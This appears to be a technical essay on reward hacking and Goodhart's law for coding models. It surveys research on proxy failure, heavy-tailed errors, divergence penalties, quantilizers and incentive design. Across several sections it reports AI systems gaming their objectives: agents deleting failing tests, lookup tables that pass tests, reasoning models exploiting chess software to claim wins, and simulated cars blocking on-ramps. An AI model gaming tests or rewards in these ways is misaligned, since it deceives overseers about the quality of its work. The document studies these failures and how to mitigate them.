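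*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) continues this work by deriving the exact conditions under which Markov rewards can express multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a coding agent might be required to always be able to restore the previous version of a program. Two agents might make identical edits and never need to restore anything, even though only one of them could. A reward based only on the edits would give both the same score. To tell them apart, the scorer would have to check whether a usable backup exists.

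## Goodhart's law: how a measure fails when it is pursued

A score can rank a team's existing programs correctly but become misleading once a model trains on it. Economists and other social scientists described this problem long before coding models existed.

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a regularity in economic data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that prices rise faster whenever a certain kind of deposit grows quickly. If it restricts those deposits to hold down inflation, banks and their customers can move money into accounts that the restriction doesn't cover. Inflation may then continue while the deposits stay flat, so deposit growth no longer predicts inflation.

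The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim, versions of which date from 1969. He argued that using a social indicator to make decisions invites people to corrupt it and damages the activity it is supposed to monitor. When schools teach to a test, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets worse.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 paper on British universities. She took the idea from Keith Hoskin and was writing about exams, which distinguish less well between students as good results become the expectation. A coding benchmark likewise distinguishes poorly between models when they all pass nearly every test, even if none has cheated.

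Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend to" collapse. Strathern's sentence allows no exceptions, and it is false if taken literally, because some measures keep working after they become targets.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation can separate a proxy from its target.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when a proxy measures the target with some error, so the candidate with the highest score is probably good and probably also lucky. Suppose a model writes 1,000 versions of a function, and a slightly erratic automatic reviewer picks the one it scores as most readable. That version will usually be less readable than its score suggests.

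In *extremal* Goodhart, the search reaches candidates unlike those for which the proxy worked. Short functions are often easier to read than long ones, so a designer might reward brevity, but a model that pursues brevity far enough will pack a whole program into one line of nested expressions. The parcel lookup table is a similar case, because passing the tests is usually a sign of correctness in programs that people write in good faith, but not in programs built from the tests' answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional case to interpolation and the extremal case to extrapolation, and adds that the extremal case is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

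*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't improve the target. Suppose careful programmers write more comments and fewer bugs. A rule that every function needs a comment will produce more comments without making anyone more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example involving a *reward model*, a model trained to predict how people would rate an answer. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, the reward model may learn to favour length. Training on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

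*Adversarial* Goodhart involves an agent with goals of its own. If a firm pays programmers for each bug they fix, some may plant bugs to fix later. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but warned that later ones might. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites a more recent experiment in which reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had to beat a chess program. Once the models inferred that they couldn't win legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to record a win.

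One act can fit several of these categories. When a coding agent deletes a failing test, this is causal because the agent raises its score without improving the code. It may also be adversarial, if the agent is pursuing a goal that its designer doesn't share. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional case doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second criticism is fair, because Goodhart described a regularity that collapses, and no regularity collapses in the simplest regressional case.

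### When selection only disappoints

Suppose a program's score on the proxy is *M* = *G* + *E*, where *G* is its true quality and *E* is an error independent of *G*. Both *G* and *E* are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If a program scores *m*, what true quality should we expect it to have?

*G* and *E* have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so once we know the total, their expected values must be equal. Those expected values also add up to *m*. Each is therefore *m*/2, which means that we should expect half of any score to be quality and half to be luck. If the variances differ, the expected quality is

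*m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*E*)).

Suppose a process draws 1,000 programs and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 averages about 3.24. The proxy has a variance of 2, so its highest score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. The winning program's expected quality is half its score, or about 2.3.

| Programs drawn | Winner's average score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality if we could select on quality itself |
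|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The winner's score overstates its quality. Selection has still helped a great deal, because a program picked at random has an expected quality of 0. Drawing more programs helps further, so the measure is still a good one even though it has become a target.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this kind of disappointment, but a designer can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* suggests using Bayes' rule, which here means halving every score. The correction doesn't change which program ranks first when all the scores are equally noisy, but it can when they aren't. Suppose one program scores 4 on a quick check whose error has a variance of 3, and another scores 3 on a thorough check whose error has a variance of 1. By the formula above, their expected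 qualities are 1 and 1.5, so the program with the lower score is the better choice.

A team that only wants a fair estimate of the winner's quality can score it again using a second check whose errors are independent of the first's. This is one reason to keep some tests out of the selection process.

### When selection stops helping

The argument for splitting the score in half holds for any distribution with a finite mean, not only the normal, provided that quality and error have the same distribution. Pursuing a high score becomes a problem when extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality.

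The *tail* of a distribution is the probability of extreme values. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Formally, e^(*tx*) × P(*X* > *x*) goes to infinity as *x* grows, for every *t* > 0. The normal distribution has a light tail. A single draw from a heavy-tailed distribution can be far larger than all the others.

Suppose a team rewards code for speed, as measured by a timer. The timer's error is usually normally distributed, as before, but one program in 1,000 happens to make the timer malfunction and gets an enormous false score. These false scores are unrelated to quality and vary so widely that the program with the largest one is always selected. If no program makes the timer malfunction, selection works as it did in the last table. Otherwise, the selected program is in effect random, with an expected quality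 of 0.

| Programs drawn | Chance that none upsets the timer | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.0 |

Choosing the highest-scoring program from 100 draws gives a better program than choosing from 10, but choosing from 10,000 gives one no better than a single draw, even though the top score keeps rising with the number of draws.

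Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that:

- the error is independent of the target;
- the error is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means that when two errors have a very large sum, one huge error is almost always responsible;
- the target has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error.

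If a process then keeps only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, their expected quality falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues also prove that expected quality instead rises without limit if quality has no upper limit, the error is independent of quality, and the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also model the proxy as the goal plus an error. They find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the error is normally distributed. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. In the lower half of the timer table, higher scores likewise go with lower quality.

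Developers often try to limit such damage by penalising a model for moving away from the model they started with. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence*, the sum over all answers *x* of *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)), where *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the new and old models write *x*. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty isn't enough if the reward is heavy-tailed, because a model can then have an expected reward as high as you like with a divergence as close to zero as you like.

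Such a model gets enormous rewards slightly more often. Suppose the old model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a program that upsets the timer and gets a false reward of a million. The new model writes such a program once in 100,000 tries and otherwise behaves as before, so the rest of its programs are no better. Its average reward rises by 10, but its KL divergence from the old model is only about 0.00015.

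Training won't necessarily find such a model. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and divergence are more likely to rise together, which leaves room for real improvement. They also point out that a bounded reward rules out this particular failure. A reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise has no heavy tail, although the lookup table still earns it. Capping the reward for speed-ups at tenfold makes the broken timer much less harmful, but it also removes the incentive to find a real hundredfold speed-up.

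### Whether real rewards meet the conditions

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. When the larger one scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, its rewards were roughly normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's rewards also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best one in 1% of its answers would gain only about 0.026 in average reward at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is far less reward relative to divergence than in the broken timer example.

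This is mildly reassuring. But neither reward model was designed for code, both are small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings. The researchers also measured the rewards rather than the errors, although they argue that heavy-tailed errors would normally show up in the rewards. Run times and speed-ups seem more likely to have heavy tails than reward model scores do, because one bug can change a run time or speed-up by a factor of a million.

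Light tails help only if the error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this condition. They use this to explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under heavy optimisation, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues examined had light tails.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate the point with an unbiased score. Suppose quality is normally distributed with variance 1. Mediocre programs, with a quality between −1 and 1, get scores with an error of variance 4, while all other programs get exact scores. A program that scores 10 is then far more likely to be a mediocre one with a lucky score than one with a quality of 10. As selection gets stricter, expected quality levels off. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the best of the mediocre programs need the least luck to reach a high score. Their main point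 still holds, since expected quality would keep rising without limit if the errors were independent of quality and had equally light tails.

### Keeping the pressure low

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works on the behaviour they already see. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking on this basis. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation *r* with the target over the behaviour of some base model. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy lowers the target below its level under the base model.

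They then prove a guarantee. Suppose a model writes one program at a time, and measure gains over the base model in standard deviations. Then

gain in target ≥ (1/*r*) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)).

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new model has moved from the base model. It is the ratio of the new model's probability of writing a program to the base model's, averaged over the new model's programs, minus 1. If the new model picks at random from the top tenth of the base model's programs, each of those programs becomes ten times as likely, so χ² is 9.

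The table below applies the guarantee to three levels of selection, assuming the proxy's scores are normally distributed. The earlier example with normal error had a correlation of 0.71.

| Pick at random from | Guaranteed gain, *r* = 0.71 | *r* = 0.90 | *r* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top half | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| the top tenth | none | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| the top hundredth | none | none | 1.27 |

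The guarantee doesn't require the designer to know how the error behaves in its tail, but it depends heavily on *r*, which is hard to estimate when large errors are rare. Suppose the broken timer adds 1,000 to the score of one program in 1,000. The true correlation between score and quality is then only about 0.03. If reviewers grade 200 programs to estimate it, there is an 82% chance that they see no broken timer, in which case they will probably put *r* near 0.71. Capping the scores before calculating the correlation makes this mistake less serious.

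Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty based on χ² in five environments. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the target was short commutes. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could move freely. The true reward started at −2,280, and it fell to −57,380 without a penalty but rose to −1,150 with the χ² penalty. The researchers also trained a language model, using a larger reward model as the target. Its true reward started at 16.37 and fell to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose to 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty.

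These figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way. The guarantee can also hold when no improvement is possible.

For agents that act over many steps, the researchers recommend penalising changes in the situations an agent reaches as well as changes in its actions. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took patients far outside the healthy range. A coding agent that skips one more check at each step could similarly end up with a very different program.

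Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the same definition further. They consider every reward that has a correlation of *r* with the proxy, and train an agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If *m* is the gain in the proxy, again in standard deviations, their guarantee is

gain in target ≥ *rm* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *m*²).

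For the top half of programs and *r* = 0.71, this gives 0.14 instead of 0.13. The researchers report that agents trained in this way beat those of Laidlaw and colleagues on worst-case reward in five environments. Their method maximises worst-case reward, so it is more informative that average rewards were also higher and steadier over a large range of correlations. Their analysis also shows that the guarantee covers only kinds of code that the base model already writes. For any other kind, the correlation gives no information, and the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low.

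Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, has proposed systems that pick at random from the best options, as the table does with programs. She calls such a system a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with the example of an AI system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if that causes a crash.

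A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction *q* makes any program at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base model. If the base model writes a program that deletes customer data once in 100,000 attempts, a quantilizer using the top 1% will write one at most once in 1,000. Drawing 100 programs and keeping the best also makes any program at most 100 times as likely. Training with reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, and can turn a one-in-a-billion program into a model's usual answer.

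The limit also applies to good programs. If the base model produces an excellent design once in a million attempts, the same quantilizer will produce one at most once in 10,000.

### Does optimisation need a fixed limit?

Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. They start from the gap between what developers want and any objective developers can write down. Whether more optimisation helps or harms depends on how the tail of that gap compares with the tail of the goal. Developers can't express the goal mathematically, so they can't compare the tails or know in advance where more optimisation starts to do harm. Maier and colleagues are mainly worried about losing control of AI systems, which would be irreversible, but the reasoning above applies equally to code.

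The claim about tails relies on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper and on *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), which drops the assumption that error and goal are independent. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that these results are proven only for specific families of distributions, but they still consider harmful optimisation a plausible default because the gap can grow in any of the many directions that the objective leaves unconstrained. This worry is reasonable, but they offer no measurements of the tails.

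The weakest step in the argument is the inference that if nobody can express the goal, nobody can find the point at which the measure fails. Reviewers can grade code even if they can't define good code. In the timer example, grading ordinary programs would probably miss the problem, since only one in 1,000 upsets the timer. Grading the winners would expose it quickly. When the process draws 1,000 programs, 63% of the winning scores are false, so ten winners would almost certainly include at least one false score. A team could raise the pressure in stages and go back a stage when the grades fell.

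This method finds the breaking point only by going past it. That is acceptable for programs in an isolated test environment, but not for an agent whose mistakes nobody can undo. The case for setting a limit in advance is therefore much stronger for such agents than for code that people review before using it.

A fixed limit is also hard to set when the breaking point is unknown. If a timer fails on one program in 1,000, drawing 100 programs is sensible, but drawing 10,000 is useless. If it fails on one in a million, drawing 10,000 gives an expected quality of 2.7, compared with 1.8 for drawing 100. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee gives a principled limit, but a cautious one. At a correlation of 0.71, it doesn't extend even to selecting the top tenth, although much stricter selection still helps when errors are normally distributed.

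Increasing optimisation pressure in stages works only if reviewers can recognise the faults in the code that scores best. They would probably notice a millionfold speed-up, but might easily miss a design that causes trouble only when somebody has to change it a year later.

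## What happens to qualities the objective leaves out

A quality that the objective leaves out often gets worse, because the model can raise its score by giving some of it up. For example, a design that will be hard to change next year doesn't lower a model's score on today's tests.

### Paying for one task out of two

Economists have studied this problem in pay schemes. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while critics thought they would teach to the test and neglect skills such as creative thinking. Both can be right, because a bonus affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

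Suppose a programmer divides ten hours a week between features, which the firm counts, and clarity, which nobody measures. Spending *f* hours on features produces √*f* units, and spending *c* hours on clarity produces √*c* units, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The firm and the programmer both value a unit of features as much as a unit of clarity, but the programmer also receives a bonus *b* for each unit of features. The programmer therefore maximises (1 + *b*)√*f* + √*c*, which gives *f*/*c* = (1 + *b*)².

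| Bonus *b* | Hours on features | Hours on clarity | Features produced | Total value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 3.10 | 3.72 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.15 | 3.46 |

The feature count rises by 41% from the top row to the bottom, while the total value falls by 23%. A manager who sees only the count would conclude that each increase in the bonus had worked.

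The firm does best here by paying no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more extreme version of this for a building contractor who will work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them. If he is offered any bonus for finishing on time, he spends no hours on unmeasured work such as attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that work, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even though the completion date is easy to check. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward punctuality, while commercial building contracts, which specify quality more fully, often do.

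Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that contracts that base pay on a measure other than the employer's objective generally give imperfect incentives, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. How well they work depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Prendergast (1999), reviewing research on incentives, reports that empirical studies had found workers shifting towards the tasks they were paid for.

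A fixed wage has no direct equivalent in reinforcement learning, because a model learns nothing from a constant reward. The closest a developer can come is to train less hard on the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest.

### Spending a quality down

In the programmer's case, work on clarity almost stopped, but the existing code stayed as clear as before. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses an agent that can also use up what is already there.

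In the model, the world has *L* attributes, all of which a person values, but the agent's objective mentions only *J* of them. Resources limit which combinations of attributes are possible. A state *s* is feasible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* rises with every attribute, so lowering one attribute always frees resources for another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent keeps changing the world to raise its objective as far as it can.

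If the agent settles in a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes.

Suppose a team can add features quickly by taking shortcuts, and each shortcut does more damage than the last, so that adding *f* features removes *f*²/10 units of clarity. If a feature and a unit of clarity are each worth 1, the net gain is *f* − *f*²/10. Five features bring a net gain of 2.5, ten bring none, and twenty bring a net loss of 20. An agent that counts only features has no reason to stop at five, where the net gain is highest.

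Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions under which losses can be arbitrarily large. First, for any given level of value, the set of feasible states that reach it must be bounded. This roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, which tends to happen when returns diminish and costs rise. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough minimum. The clerk's throwaway script fails the second condition because clarity hardly matters there.

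Optimization degrades an omitted quality only where doing so raises the score, so the assumption that all attributes share a resource needs checking for code. It holds for input checks, which take up part of a model's limited output and may cause a test to fail. It hardly holds for variable names. A model gains nothing in tests by writing `w` in place of `weight_kg`, so an objective that omits names lets them drift without pushing them in either direction.

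One remedy is to let the agent change only the attributes the objective includes. Every gain in the objective is then a real gain, but the agent has to recognise the attributes its designer left out and hold them constant.

The other remedy is to update the objective while the agent works. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and either issues a new objective or switches the agent off. If the agent might destroy a great deal of clarity for a tiny gain in features, the best guaranteed result is zero, which the person gets by switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, one that sacrifices an attribute only to improve the objective. The person should then include the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the most value per unit of resource, and revise the list as sensitivities change. In the shortcuts example,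 features belong in the objective until the team has five. The next feature would then add only as much value as the lost clarity takes away, so the person stops the agent and keeps the gain of 2.5. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state, provided that value has diminishing returns and the resources needed to increase an attribute don't fall as it grows.

This guarantee requires the person to see every attribute at each interval, including attributes the objective can't express and those, like clarity, whose loss may not show until later. It also requires the agent to work slowly enough for the person to react, and not to interfere with the updates.

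*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers what happens if nobody updates the objective. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software that runs an energy grid, and its objective counts power cuts and passed simulation tests. An agent that edited the code at random would probably do little harm, because getting a change accepted takes skill, but a far more capable agent could do a great deal. The paper proves that, under its conditions, a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information or limits the agent's capabilities. With the right limit, the agent can still produce valuable results. One condition is that maximising an unrelated objective would end far worse than leaving the world alone, which is easier to accept for an agent that runs a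 grid than for one that writes a single function.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Some omissions are harmless, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a condition for when they are in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does, such as the probabilities with which a model writes each possible program. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* on a set of policies if they rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

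The paper illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic, worth 1, above a clean bedroom and kitchen, worth 2. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave out qualities if their combined value is no greater than that of any single quality it includes.

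This works because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Once policies can involve chance, almost every omission becomes hackable. Take the three parcel functions, with true scores of 1 for the lookup table, 2 for the tangled version and 3 for the clear one. Let the proxy be 1 for code that charges every parcel correctly and 0 otherwise. It ignores clarity, but it never ranks a worse function above a better one. Now compare two models:

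| Model | Expected proxy | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes the tangled version | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Writes the clear version 90% of the time and the lookup table 10% | 0.9 | 2.8 |

The proxy favours the first model, but the true score favours the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the set contains every policy that involves chance, unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the rewards treats all policies alike. This is because expected reward is a weighted average, so a proxy that gets any of the gaps between outcomes wrong will also rank some mixture of outcomes wrongly. Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy score, or only policies that are nearly free of chance, doesn't prevent this.

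Limiting the policies to a finite list helps, because one can then find an unhackable proxy by gradually changing the true reward and stopping when two policies it ranked differently become tied. Choosing among three finished functions involves such a list, and the correctness proxy is safe for that choice. Training isn't limited to a finite list, because it can shift a model's probabilities by any amount.

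A hackable proxy doesn't have to cause hacking. If training on correctness starts from the second model, it will remove the lookup tables and might replace them with either clear or tangled functions. Skalse and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues, who wrote imperfect proxies for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true one, which training is unlikely to find. Laidlaw and colleagues reject the definition as too strict and define proxies by correlation instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but applies it to just two policies, a reference policy and the one that does best on the repaired reward. That is enough to rule out the outcome developers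 fear most, in which training raises the score but produces a policy worse than the reference.

### Whether more tools make it worse

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents. They start from five axioms:

- quality has at least two dimensions;
- the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has;
- the agent responds to the evaluation;
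- the agent's resources are finite;
- tools interact, so that pairs of tools create new dimensions of quality.

The agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of qualities. For a measured quality *i*, the weight is λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is the weight in the reward, *w*ᵢ is the weight the designer would choose, and λ is how far the reward drives the agent's behaviour. For an unmeasured quality, the weight is only (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than the designer would choose.

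Their *distortion index* is the agent's weight on a quality divided by the designer's. For the programmer with a bonus of 1, λ = 0.5 and every *r* and *w* is 1, so the index is 1 for features and 0.5 for clarity. Wang and Huang suggest calculating the index before deployment by asking experts for the designer's weights and testing how the reward model responds to each quality. The lowest values should then show which qualities an agent will skimp on.

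The index is less reliable for measured qualities. Wang and Huang claim that a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. But if the reward's weight on features falls to 0.8, the index for features falls to 0.9, and the programmer still spends 7.6 hours on them instead of the ideal 5. This happens because the total number of hours is fixed, so only the ratio between the weights affects how the programmer divides them.

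The finite evaluation in the second axiom matters less than it seems, because Wang and Huang's proof relies on some qualities having no weight in the reward. That is true of many objectives, but it doesn't follow from using a single number. Wang and Huang answer the objection that one overall score could judge everything by saying that a single score covers only one dimension. But a single number can depend on many qualities, and if the reward were the designer's own weighted sum of them, the agent would divide its effort ideally.

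They argue that an agent with *T* tools has at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the share of pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 dimensions and a hundred give 5,050. A team that can run five checks per tool covers up to 91% of the dimensions with ten tools and up to 10% with a hundred. As the number of tools grows, coverage falls towards zero if evaluation effort grows more slowly than the square of that number. The arithmetic holds if each check covers one dimension, but a test of a whole task can exercise many pairs of tools at once.

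Wang and Huang's model doesn't imply that hacking gets worse without limit as coverage falls, although they conclude that it does. If the evaluation measured nothing, every weight would be (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ and the agent would divide its effort ideally. Suppose the programmer is responsible for *N* equally valued qualities and gets a bonus of 1 for only one of them. The firm loses 5% of the achievable value with two qualities, 3.5% with ten and 0.5% with a hundred, because the programmer puts a smaller share of effort into the rewarded quality as *N* grows.

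The conclusion does hold for an agent driven by the reward alone. Such an agent puts all its effort into the *K* measured qualities and, with the same square-root returns, achieves √(*K*/*N*) of the possible value, or 10% if the evaluation measures one quality in a hundred. Whether extra tools make hacking worse therefore depends on how much of the agent's good behaviour survives training, which can't be inferred from the number of tools.

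### When one quality helps another

The main objection to these results is that good qualities often support each other. A programmer who tidies the pricing code may add the next tariff faster and with fewer mistakes. Rewarding new features could therefore also encourage clear code.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for this. If the employer can measure features exactly and clarity not at all, the best bonus per unit of features is

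*b*\* = (value of a feature) − (clarity lost per extra feature) × (value of clarity).

If a feature and a unit of clarity are each worth 1, and each extra feature reduces clarity by half a unit, the best bonus per feature is 0.5. If each extra feature increases clarity by half a unit, the best bonus is 1.5, more than the feature is worth. If each extra feature reduces clarity by more than one unit, the firm should penalise features.

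Now suppose that in the ten-hour example, each hour spent on clarity raises the output of feature work by 10%, so the programmer produces √*f* × (1 + 0.1*c*) units of features.

| Bonus *b* | Hours on clarity before | Hours on clarity if it helps features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| unlimited | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Even a programmer who pursues only features now spends a third of the week on clarity. With a bonus of 9, the firm loses 5% of the achievable value, compared with 23% before.

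The objection is therefore strong, but it doesn't remove the problem. The firm would still like six hours on clarity, and every increase in the bonus moves the programmer further from that. Wang and Huang likewise accept that effort on measured qualities can benefit unmeasured ones, but argue that this reduces the distortion without eliminating it. And if an hour on clarity raises feature output by 5% or less, a large enough bonus again pushes time on clarity towards zero.

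Timing matters even more. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula includes how one task makes another easier for the *worker*, but not any extra value the employer gets from having both results. If tidy code speeds up work only after the firm has paid the bonus, the programmer gains nothing from it and the middle column applies again. A coding model that is rewarded for writing one function and never returns to the code is in the same position. So even if the models that pass the most tests also write the clearest code, training harder on tests may not make any model's code clearer.

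### Treating the objective as evidence

An agent could also stop taking the written objective literally. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose that it treat the objective as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers choose an objective because it produces good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

P(target | written objective) ∝ P(written objective | target) × P(target).

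In one example, a designer writes a robot's reward with only grass and dirt in mind. When the robot meets lava, the reward gives no reliable guidance, because the designer would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or deadly. An agent that recognises this uncertainty and avoids risk will go around the lava.

Clarity can play the same role as the lava. Suppose a designer tests the objective "count the features" on throwaway scripts, where clarity makes no difference. An agent that later works on the firm's main product assigns equal probability to a unit of clarity being worth 0 or 1, and the written objective doesn't change those odds. A quick edit would add 10 features and remove 8 units of clarity, so it is worth either 10 or 2, an average of 6. A careful edit would add 8 features and leave clarity unchanged, so it is worth 8 either way. The agent should choose the careful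 edit, although the written objective favours the quick one.

If the designer had instead seen the agent make a mess of long-lived code and kept the objective anyway, that would be evidence that clarity is worthless. If a designer is eight times as likely to keep the objective in that situation when clarity is worthless, the probability that clarity is worthless rises to 8/9. The quick edit is then worth about 9.1 on average, more than the careful one, but an agent that compared worst cases would still prefer the careful edit.

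The method protects only qualities that the agent can recognise and considers potentially valuable. It also needs a realistic account of how designers choose objectives. A designer who cares about clarity might see the messy code and still keep the objective because nobody had a way to measure clarity. An agent that took this as a sign of indifference would sacrifice clarity with more confidence than before.

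## Measures computed from the code itself

An objective can include clarity only if someone finds a way to compute it. Programmers have proposed formulas for this since the 1970s, most of which count things in the program's text. These formulas produce the same result every time for the same code and take very little compute, so they are an obvious choice for a training reward.

### Four formulas

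Thomas McCabe introduced *cyclomatic complexity* in 1976. It is computed from a graph of a function, in which each node is a block of code that runs straight through and each edge is a possible jump between blocks. A function with *E* edges and *N* nodes has a complexity of *E* − *N* + 2. This equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one, so tools usually count keywords such as `if` and `while`. McCabe suggested 10 as a reasonable upper limit for one function.

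Maurice Halstead's measures, published in 1977, ignore the graph and count vocabulary. *Operators* are the symbols and keywords that do something, such as `+` and `return`, and *operands* are the names and values they act on. If a program contains *N* operators and operands in total, of which η are distinct, its *Halstead volume* is

*V* = *N* × log₂ η.

Choosing one item from a vocabulary of η takes log₂ η bits, so the volume is roughly the number of bits needed to write the program down.

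The *Maintainability Index* combines both measures with length. Paul Oman and colleagues derived it in the early 1990s by fitting a formula to engineers' ratings of a small set of Hewlett-Packard systems. In its basic form it is

171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23*G* − 16.2 ln *L*,

where *V* is the average volume per module, *G* the average cyclomatic complexity and *L* the average number of lines. Many tools multiply the result by 100/171 to get a scale that ends at 100, and higher is better.

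SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, introduced *cognitive complexity* in 2017 to account for nesting. It adds 1 for each loop, `if` or `else`, and a further 1 for each level of nesting around a loop or `if`. Two `if` statements score a total of 2 when one follows the other and 3 when one is inside the other.

### Scoring the parcel functions

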